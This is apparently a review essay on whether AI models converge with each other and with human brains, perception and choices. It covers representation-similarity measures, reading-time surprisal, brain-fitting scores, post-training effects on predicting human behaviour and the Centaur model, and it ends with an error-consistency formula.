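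Shi and colleagues found that the minimum spanning tree is less of a global test than it appears. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that two networks' trees shared. The remaining links, which join one cluster to another, agreed more often than chance, but the researchers couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size.

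They also object that comparing lists of ten neighbours is a stricter test in a larger set, so 0.135 and 0.008 describe likeness at different scales. Koepke and colleagues say much the same. The new experiments support the objection. For images and text, the overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 items, while the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starts hardly fell.

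Their more fundamental criticism of Gröger and colleagues is that calibrating the highest score can subtract the chance level of the wrong layers, because chance levels for CKA differ from layer to layer. Suppose the best match between two networks is 0.40, at layers where shuffled captions score 0.10. Another pair of layers scores 0.35, but shuffled captions score 0.30 there. Calibration then compares the highest real score, 0.40, with the highest shuffled score, about 0.30, and gives 0.14. Calibrating the best pair of layers by itself would give 0.33.

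If the highest chance level rises quickly with model size, this subtraction can cancel or even reverse a real trend. Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models, where 1 means larger models always score higher.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
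| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the layers in advance, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. Global convergence may therefore be real after all, but this result doesn't establish it, partly because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating every pair of layers before picking the highest would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it came out at −0.88.

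A smaller but more worrying finding in the same paper is that the BLOOMZ trend can change sign with a routine preparation step, which makes it shaky evidence for either side. Researchers usually clip extreme values from a network's activity before comparing it. Without clipping, the trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the only measure that had survived every other correction.

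Shared design also makes models alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, whose connections are random, had a CKA (a measure of similarity) of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones had 0.612. Two untrained networks that read the same sentences both inherit the similarities already present in the words, and training then seems to make the networks less alike. Comparisons between language models therefore call for caution. This is less of a problem when comparing image and text models, because they don't receive the same input.

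### What a representation is about

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes this point with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the pattern means "dog" and that the animal has mistaken the horse for one. But the pattern correlates even better with "dog or dimly lit horse", and if that is what it means, the animal made no mistake.

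Comparing networks can't show which reading is correct. If two networks respond identically to dogs and to dimly lit horses, they would be rated perfectly similar on either reading.

According to one family of theories, called teleosemantics, what a pattern of activity represents depends on its function. If the pattern evolved because it helped animals respond to dogs, it represents dogs, and it is an error when a horse triggers it. Language models didn't evolve, but on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, a system can also acquire such functions through learning and feedback. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a pattern of activity, as well as what triggers it.

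Landau and Keren's objection works well against the claim that models are recovering reality itself. It has less force against the more modest claim that models learn similar statistical structure, which Landau and Keren accept as a possible reading of the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. Landau and Keren seem wrong to treat the calibration result as a practical example of Fodor's problem. Calibration removes similarity that arises by chance, but even if none of the similarity between two networks were due to chance, we would still be unsure whether they represent dogs.

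### Which one is the odd one out?

None of these comparisons involves a person. Later research also compares models with brain recordings, but asking people what seems similar is simpler.

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (*VICE*, 2022), and picks the one least like the others. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which belong together when the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead.

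The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects, from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). To get a model's answer, researchers calculate how similar its representations are for each pair of the three objects. If the similarity is 0.6 for suit and car, 0.3 for flamingo and car, and 0.2 for suit and flamingo, the flamingo is the odd one out.

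Guessing would match the human answer a third of the time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the maximum score at about 67%, rather than 100%, because people disagree with each other. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible result.

### Likeness that nobody trained in

A language model can represent things somewhat as people do without being trained on similarity judgements. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from the language model LLaMA3-70B could predict the THINGS judgements, though not as accurately as is possible given how much people's judgements vary. Some of the shortfall may be because the people saw pictures while the model worked from words.

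In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of sensations are. The models' ratings correlated with people's on all six datasets. They also reproduced the colour wheel, where violet sits near red although the two are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, and the pitch spiral, where notes an octave apart are close together because they sound alike.

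These two patterns are good evidence that the models' representations resemble human ones specifically. Colours form a wheel because of how human colour vision works, whereas a machine that represented light only by its wavelength would arrange them in a line. Language models presumably learned the wheel from what people write about colour.

Huh and colleagues offer colour as support for the Platonic hypothesis, because they recovered roughly the same human layout of colours by analysing which ones occur together in photographs. But cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so even a network that learns only from photographs is learning from data shaped by human vision. Huh and colleagues also cite a finding by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues that language models' colour similarities moved closer to human ones as the models grew. That is evidence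 of convergence towards people, but only for colour, which is a small and much-discussed part of experience.

In other cases, language models match people less closely. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people paired "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint" because the two go together in life, while language models paired "cat" with "rat" and "dryer" with "dishwasher" because they are the same type of thing. The paper cautions that this is a small set of examples. If the pattern holds more widely, it is surprising, because a system trained on which words occur together might be expected to favour "meow".

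A model can also score well on one task without having a stable set of concepts. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), GPT-3's odd-one-out answers accounted for about 80% of the variation in people's. But people's concepts had much the same structure whether researchers asked them to list features, choose the odd one out, or rate pairs. The structure of GPT-3's concepts changed with the task, so its answers on one task did not reliably predict its answers on another. GPT-3 is now a very old model, but the test is still a useful check on newer claims that rest on a single task.

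### Likeness that researchers trained in

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) deliberately made vision models more human-like. They fitted a "teacher" model to human similarity judgements, then used it to produce a much larger set of human-like judgements, called AligNet, and trained other models on that set.

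Retraining had a large effect. In one test from the same paper's 2024 preprint, the accuracy of ViT-L, the vision model that had scored lowest, rose from about 35%, barely better than guessing, to 68.6%. All the retrained models scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, while agreement between one person and another was 61.9%.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being more human than they are. Suppose 70% of people pick the flamingo and 30% pick the car. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks the flamingo agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The model scores higher because it has learned to give the majority's answer every time, which no individual does.

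This experiment shows that an artificial network can arrange concepts in a human-like way, but that skill at recognising images doesn't automatically produce this arrangement. ViT-L was already a capable image classifier, and larger than some of the models that began closer to people, yet the extra training still made its arrangement much more human-like.

It isn't always clear whether researchers have found a likeness or built it in. Huh and colleagues point out that people in AI often set out to imitate human reasoning and performance. Models could become more human-like because their developers keep choosing designs that make them so, even if other kinds of intelligence would work just as well.

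## Do more capable models match human brains and perception more closely?

More capable models did match human brains and perception more closely for a while. As vision networks got better at recognising objects, they also got better at predicting how nerve cells in monkeys respond to pictures. Early improvements in language models also made them better at predicting how long people look at each word. Both trends have since stalled or reversed on several measures. The vision results are fairly consistent, but the language results depend on which part of the model researchers use and what they compare it with.

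### Fitting a model to a brain

In a typical experiment, researchers show a monkey a set of pictures while electrodes record how strongly individual nerve cells fire. They give the same pictures to a network and record the activity of the units in one layer. For each nerve cell, they then look for a weighted sum of the units that reproduces its response:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here r is the predicted response to a picture, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the activities of the units. The weights w and the constant b stay the same for every picture. The researchers choose w and b using some of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest. They need to test on new pictures because a weighted sum of thousands of activities can match almost any set of responses it was fitted to.

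Nerve cells are also noisy, so the same picture doesn't produce exactly the same response twice. Researchers therefore estimate the best correlation any model could achieve, the "noise ceiling", and divide the network's correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.8 and a network's predictions correlate with the real responses at 0.4, the network scores 0.5. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer of the network and report the best layer's score. With people, they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan that tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and fit the model to the scan in the same way.

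A good score means the layer contains the information needed to predict the brain's response, in a form a weighted sum can extract, but the network may still work differently from the brain. Suppose a nerve cell fires when the monkey sees a face. A network that detects eyes and mouths would predict the cell's firing well, but so would one that detects hair and collars, as long as the people in the test pictures have hair and wear collars.

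Models may not need training to score well at predicting brain activity. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that trained vision models and models with random connections sometimes predict the response of the human visual cortex about equally well, although they capture different parts of it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that a high score is not enough evidence of similarity and calls for stricter criteria, including causal tests. It warns that larger models could predict the brain better while working less like it.

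### Vision models rose, then stalled

In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much like nerve cells in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps it recognise objects. A network trained only to name objects even matched the nerve cells better than one trained directly to predict their responses. More accurate networks also tended to match better, so it seemed that progress in AI would by itself give neuroscientists better models of the brain.

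Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared neural networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with their likeness to primates on three benchmarks. They report that on each benchmark, likeness rose with accuracy up to a point and then levelled off or fell.

| Benchmark | What it compares | Where the trend turned |
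|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score, a public leaderboard | Responses of monkey nerve cells to whole pictures | At about 70% accuracy, when networks explained about half the variation |
| Maps of neural activity | Which parts of a picture excite monkey nerve cells | At TResNet, a streamlined version of an older design |
| ClickMe | Which parts of a picture people and networks use to recognise an object | At a network trained to resist deceptive images, which explained about half the variation in people's maps |

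For the second benchmark, they tested hundreds of networks from a standard software library. On a version of ImageNet that five people had also attempted, 111 networks were about as accurate as people, and four were better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkey nerve cells no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Higher accuracy and more training data were associated with a better match among the less accurate networks. None of the features they examined, including size, type of design and variety of training data, was associated with a better match among the more accurate ones.

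Their explanation is that accurate networks have learned visual strategies that people and monkeys don't use. In the game ClickMe, players highlight the parts of a picture that would help a virtual student recognise the object. The researchers compared these highlights with a map of how much each pixel affects a network's answer. Recent networks often relied on background textures, watermarks and printed labels. For example, if most photographs of a certain fish come from one picture agency, a network can identify the fish by the agency's watermark, which isn't how people recognise fish.

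They tested this explanation by changing the strategy. Their "harmonization" method penalises a network during training for wrong answers and for relying on different parts of the picture from those people highlighted. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found the same trade-off between accuracy and neural fit in 135 networks. For example, a network with 84.9% accuracy predicted the nerve cells no better than one with 74.3%. They then harmonized six networks, which predicted the nerve cells significantly better than any of the others. So artificial networks can match the primate brain more closely, and the features they rely on are at least part of the reason they don't. But researchers trained this likeness in, as with the vision models retrained on people's similarity judgements.

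The size of the decline is less certain. The recordings in the 2023 paper came from two monkeys that each saw only 14 pictures, and from brain areas that the researchers had located by their response to faces. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found that with larger models and more training data, the match to the brain levelled off, but they did not report a general decline. The match to behaviour kept improving. This is compatible with the ClickMe result, because two systems can give the same answers, and even make the same mistakes, while using different parts of the picture.

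Doubts about the fitting method give little reason to believe the original trend. A weighted sum of thousands of units is a lenient test, so a high score is more suspect than a low one, although a small set of pictures can also hide a real match.

The levelling-off is a problem for the argument that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, which would lead us to expect the most accurate networks to be the most brain-like. One reply is that these networks learn to label internet photographs, while a monkey sees a moving world and has to do more with objects than identify them. Linsley and colleagues therefore want to train networks on experiences closer to an animal's, such as moving through realistic scenes, though they acknowledge that earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results.

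### Surprisal and reading times

For language, much of the evidence comes from reading. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, and a language model gives a probability for every word, so researchers can check whether the model finds the same words unexpected. They convert the probability to "surprisal":

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

After "She buttered the", a model might give "toast" a probability of 1/2 and "keyboard" a probability of 1/1,024. "Toast" then has a surprisal of 1 bit and "keyboard" has a surprisal of 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal take more effort to read.

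To score a model, researchers first predict people's reading times from simple features such as each word's length and frequency. Then they add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves:

gain = LL(simple features + surprisal) − LL(simple features)

LL is the log-likelihood, which is higher when a formula makes the observed reading times more probable. The times come from eye-tracking or from self-paced reading, in which people press a button to see each new word.

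At first, models that predicted text better also predicted human reading times better. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) describes how this changed as models grew. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that surprisal fits reading times best when a model has trained on about 2 billion tokens, under 1% of GPT-3's training text. With more training, the model keeps improving at predicting text, but its surprisal fits reading times less well. Larger models also tend to fit worse than smaller ones.

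One explanation is that large models predict rare words too well. After "the capital of Burkina Faso is", a large model will give "Ouagadougou" a high probability, but many readers will slow down at the word. Oh and colleagues found that powerful models give uncommon nouns and adjectives relatively low surprisal, so predictions based on surprisal underestimate how long people spend reading them. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the test passages from the training text, so it wasn't due to the models memorising those passages.

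Michaelov and Levy suggest a more general explanation, that reading times mostly follow very simple statistics. An n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 words. A bigram model uses only the word immediately before. They compared reading times with n-gram statistics from six large collections of text. Word frequency and bigrams generally fit best, and the fit got worse as the n-grams included more preceding words.

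They then followed three families of neural language models through training, using eye-tracking data from people reading short passages and a novel. The more a model's surprisal resembled that of an n-gram model, the better it generally fitted reading times. In the Pythia family, similarity to a bigram model correlated at 0.97 or higher with fit to the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it.

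The timing of eye movements makes this plausible. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs part of that time to plan the next eye movement. Michaelov and Levy estimate that the eyes often have to start leaving a word before the reader has fully worked out how the previous one fits into the sentence. The reader could still use a crude expectation based on the last word or two. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people understand sentences this way, and they accept that more distant words can also affect reading.

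Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for a cause inside the models. Language models contain "attention heads", which control how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. At a certain point in training, some heads quickly specialise, a change Aoyama and Wilcox call a phase transition. One kind learns to copy, so if "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in the text and "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Dalloway" more probable.

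In the small models they trained, the change came after about 64 million tokens, while in Pythia it came after about 2 billion. In both cases, the fit to reading times peaked at about the same point as the change, which suggests nothing is special about 2 billion tokens. This held for three of the four sets of reading data.

The evidence for a cause is weaker. Switching off individual heads had no consistent effect, and none of the correlations remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. But when the specialised heads were discouraged from tracking grammatical links throughout training, the models ended up fitting reading times better than ordinary ones, although in many cases the fit still declined.

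These explanations are compatible. Specialised heads help a model use distant context, which moves its predictions further from those of an n-gram model and is especially useful for rare words. All three are also consistent with Griffiths's argument about human limits, since a language model can use thousands of earlier words at once and a reader can't.

None of them covers every text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes on the same Chinese text and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The figures are gains in predicting the total time readers spent on each word, and they are comparable only within a row because the sets contain different amounts of data.

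| What people read | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fit reading times better on the novel and worse on the encyclopedia-style passages, while a medium-sized model fit best on the news reports. The n-gram explanation accounts for only part of this. Late in training, the largest model's surprisal moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel as on the news. Yet on the novel its fit to reading times fell by at most 3% from its peak, compared with 24% to 41% on the news. People may read stories differently, but data from one novel isn't enough to establish that.

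### Human-like in the middle

All these studies of surprisal use the model's final prediction. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that this has made large models look less human-like than they are. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activity of an internal layer directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

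Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 21 models, with up to 66 billion parameters, on 15 datasets. The last layer was often not the best. On data from people reading a set of stories at their own pace, the average gain, in the paper's units, was 23.6 for the first fifth of the layers and 7.1 for the last fifth. When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models generally matched or beat smaller ones.

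Fast measures tended to match early layers, and slow ones later layers. In the Maze task, readers have to choose which of two words continues the sentence, so they can't move on before making sense of it. On the same stories, the gain for Maze times was 1.6 in the first fifth of the layers and 31.8 in the last fifth. Later layers also tended to be better for the N400, an electrical signal that peaks at the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is usually larger for unexpected words.

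However, larger models still fitted the Maze times for those stories worse, even at their best layer, and results across 13 languages were mixed. Larger models also usually have more layers, so picking the best layer favours them by chance, as it does in comparisons between networks. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because for several sets of reading data, around 80% of a large model's internal layers beat the best final-layer score in its family.

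Large models are "human-like internally" in the predictions of their early layers, rather than in their final output. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that these layers make less use of context and that their surprisal is closer to a bigram model's, so their result agrees with Michaelov and Levy's. The early predictions resemble a hurried reader's. Later layers improve on them and become less reader-like.

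### Bigger models have more numbers to fit

Other researchers use a layer's whole activity instead of surprisal, fitting a weighted sum of it to reading times or brain scans, as was done with monkeys viewing pictures. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text also fitted both kinds of data better. But a larger model usually has more units in each layer, so the sum has more weights that can be adjusted to fit the data.

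Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2026), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly*, separated the two effects by comparing each model with an untrained version that had the same design but random connections. The untrained models also tended to predict the human data better as they got larger. A random network can do this because it still combines recent words in many different ways, and some of the combinations happen to be useful.

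Lin and colleagues compared the scores of trained Pythia models with those of untrained versions of the same models, using five datasets and four depths in the models. This comparison matters because a larger model can score higher even when training added less. If a small model scores 0.20 trained and 0.10 untrained, and a large one scores 0.22 and 0.18, training added 0.10 to the small model and only 0.04 to the large one. In 14 of the 20 cases, training added significantly less as models grew, and in the other six the trend was in the same direction. On three of the five datasets, including both sets of brain scans, the gain from training fell to zero at around a few billion parameters.

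This seriously weakens the rising scores as evidence that larger models are more brain-like. It is weaker evidence that larger models are less brain-like, because even when training adds nothing to a score, the trained model and its untrained twin may predict different parts of the brain's response, as happened with some of the vision models in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for size in another way, by taking the same number of units from every model, and found that the fit neither rose nor fell with model size.

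Lin and colleagues also do not refute Kuribayashi and colleagues, who used one surprisal value per word regardless of model size. Kuribayashi and colleagues used N400 data, which record an electrical signal, while Lin and colleagues used fMRI, which measures blood oxygen over several seconds. Other results also differ between the N400 and fMRI. Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2026 that better language models fit the N400 better but not reading times, while Lin and Schuler reported that surprisal from larger models fits fMRI data worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues list testing surprisal from internal layers on fMRI data as a next step, which would show whether their result extends beyond the N400.

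## Do AI models make human choices and human errors?

Language models reproduce many human choices and some human errors, but the training that turns them into assistants usually makes them less human-like in this respect. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are getting better at predicting what people do in psychology experiments. The gap between base models and assistants is also growing.

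Errors are especially useful evidence, because two systems are unlikely to share a peculiar mistake by chance.

### Twenty-six million human responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison so far, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. The tasks include gambles, economic games, memory tests, moral dilemmas and spotting phishing emails.

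In one experiment, people press one key if a compound is a real English word and another if it isn't. The participant in a sample transcript correctly rejects "bunkpunk" and accepts "bloodshed", but also rejects "seaplane", which is a real word. To predict this person well, a model has to allow for such mistakes. A model that predicts responses as if everyone knew English perfectly will give the rejection of "seaplane" almost no probability.

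Binz and colleagues tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. They gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person actually did. They call a good match "behavioural alignment", which is separate from whether a system has good values. The score is the average negative log-likelihood over N responses:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln P(response | the session so far)

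A lower score means a closer match. Suppose 70% of people choose a gamble. A model that gives the gamble a probability of 0.70 scores 0.61, while one that gives it 0.95 scores 0.93. Both models identify the more popular choice, but the second fits people worse. It even does worse than a model that gives both options 0.50, which scores 0.69, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the odd-one-out task, a model could beat individual people by always giving the majority's answer, but doing so would worsen its score on this measure.

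### The gap widens with each generation

The base model beat its post-trained counterpart in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The average d was 0.14 for reasoning models, 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

Alibaba's base Qwen models improved with each of four generations, but the average gap between them and the instruction-following versions rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

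All of these effects are small by the usual rule of thumb, which treats a d of 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.16 would mean that a random score from the assistant was worse than a random score from the base model about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The result's consistency is more impressive than its size. However, the trend across generations comes from a single developer, and none of the three families includes a closed frontier model, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

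Post-trained models may be too decisive, like the model that gave the gamble 0.95, but that can't be the only cause of this result. Binz and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of options. Accuracy is how often the model's most probable response was the one the person gave. Raising the gamble's probability from 0.70 to 0.95 leaves accuracy at 70%, because the model still favours the same option. The post-trained models were also less accurate, so they must sometimes favour an option that people choose less often.

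The gap appeared in every kind of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports an average effect size (d) of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites the rules of thumb people use. Earlier research had found that base models also predict reading times better than their instruction-trained versions do.

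Many researchers try to make a model imitate a particular person by giving it details such as the person's age, nationality and education. On Psych-201, these details made almost no difference to how well the model matched individual responses, with an effect size (d) of at most 0.02 in either direction.

### What people approve of and what they do

Post-training may teach a model how people think they should behave, which often differs from how they actually behave. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this idea with 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion and price negotiation, and in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other,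 but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

Shapira and colleagues compared models in pairs, counting which model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well or either model rarely gave a valid answer. The result depended on whether the players had interacted before.

| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
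|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Two-player games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

People's choices in the one-round games were fairly close to game theory, correlating at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models', with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28. Over several rounds, people bluff, build reputations and retaliate, and the base models predicted this behavior better than the post-trained models did. This reversal also counts against the idea that post-training just damages models, since general damage should have made their predictions worse in every setting.

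Shapira and colleagues explain the shift with a theoretical result about a common kind of post-training, which rewards approved answers but penalises a model for moving too far from its base version. The ideal outcome of this training is

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where r(x) is the reward for response x, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its base version. Suppose the base model gives cooperation a probability of 0.70 and retaliation 0.30, the reward for cooperating is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies cooperation's weight by e², or about 7.4, relative to retaliation's, and its probability rises to about 0.95. If 70% of people cooperate, the model has become overconfident.

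Now suppose the other player has just cheated, and the base model correctly gives cooperation a probability of only 0.30. The same reward raises it to 0.76, so the new model predicts the wrong response. One mechanism could produce both the overconfidence and the loss of accuracy on Psych-201. However, the rewards in this example are invented, and nobody has shown that this mechanism caused the Psych-201 results.

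The lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain. The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 to three lotteries that 30%, 50% and 70% of people choose. These probabilities correlate perfectly with the share of people choosing each lottery, but they are far too extreme, so the model's negative log-likelihood is poor.

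The small gap for economic games in Psych-201 may also come from averaging opposite effects. The collection includes repeated and one-round games from the same earlier experiments that Shapira and colleagues used, and they found that different models did better on the two kinds of game.

The game results have two limits. The people were playing against language models, though nobody told them so for certain, and all 120 pairs were open models. The base model's advantage grew with size, but researchers can't repeat the comparison on closed models whose base versions are unavailable.

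### More rational than people

Researchers can still compare closed models directly with people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 open and closed models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. They also calculated the choices of an imaginary player who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. For example, this player would choose a 70% chance of $100, worth $70 on average, over a guaranteed $65, while many people would take the $65.

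The frontier reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like the imaginary player, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. People's choices correlated with that player's at only 0.14. No frontier model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42, and the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational models did.

These figures probably exaggerate how irrational people are in general. Ge and colleagues used three underlying pairs of gambles, and they think those pairs emphasised the ways people depart from maximising their payoff. Developers have also released stronger models since.

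Comparisons between paired open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B was far closer to the payoff-maximiser than the ordinary assistant version, and somewhat less like people. But the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B was slightly more like people than its conversational version, so training a model to reason doesn't always make its choices less human. Larger models also tended to be closer than smaller ones to both people and the payoff-maximiser. A model can move closer to both by becoming less erratic.

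The conversational models were less rational than the reasoning models, but often in ways that people were not. Their choices depended heavily on which option came first and on whether the wording described gains or losses. People, like the reasoning models, were much less sensitive to either. A model's irrational choice can therefore be a sign of human-like thinking only if people make the same choice.

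The format of the question also mattered. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, the choices of all the frontier models became more similar to people's. For the reasoning models, this was probably because people's choices had moved closer to theirs, since people chose more like the payoff-maximiser when given the list.

### Centaur

Developers can also make a model more human-like by training it further for that purpose. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training rewarded the model only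 for predicting human responses, not for predicting the instructions.

They then tested Centaur on people whose data it had not seen. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur's score is roughly equivalent to assigning a typical probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 56% for Llama.

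Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments it had not been trained on. One kept the structure of a familiar task but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task that had always had two. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, the score improved from 1.92 to 1.65.

Centaur shared at least one human weakness. In a study of economic games, people had to predict the choices of either a human or an artificial player, and they struggled with the artificial one. Centaur's predictions were 64% accurate for the human players and 35% accurate for the artificial ones.

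When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks in Psych-201 that it had not trained on, its human-likeness improved by an average of d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This gain is larger than any of the average losses they reported from ordinary post-training. So further training usually makes a base model less human-like, but it doesn't have to. The effect depends on what the training rewards, and commercial developers have little reason to reward human-like answers such as rejecting "seaplane".

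Critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about inferring that a model shares the mechanisms of human thought because it reproduces people's behaviour. Good predictions of behaviour, like good predictions of brain recordings, aren't enough to establish that the mechanisms match. But this objection is about internal steps and doesn't weaken the evidence about behaviour.

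### Whose mistakes do models share?

Some language models have made the same mistakes as people. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that intuitive errors like this had emerged in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, show "content effects", in which the subject of an argument affects how well they judge its logic. For instance, people are more likely to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion.

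Post-training doesn't remove every bias. In 2024, Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions introduced some biases that the base models lacked. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that language models showed stronger biases than people did when making moral decisions.

As models improve, their remaining mistakes become more like each other's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with an extension of "error consistency", a score that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

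k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly, by chance they would both be right on 81 and both wrong on one, so c_exp is 0.82. If they share five of their ten mistakes, they are both right on 85 questions and both wrong on five, so c_obs is 0.90 and k is about 0.44.

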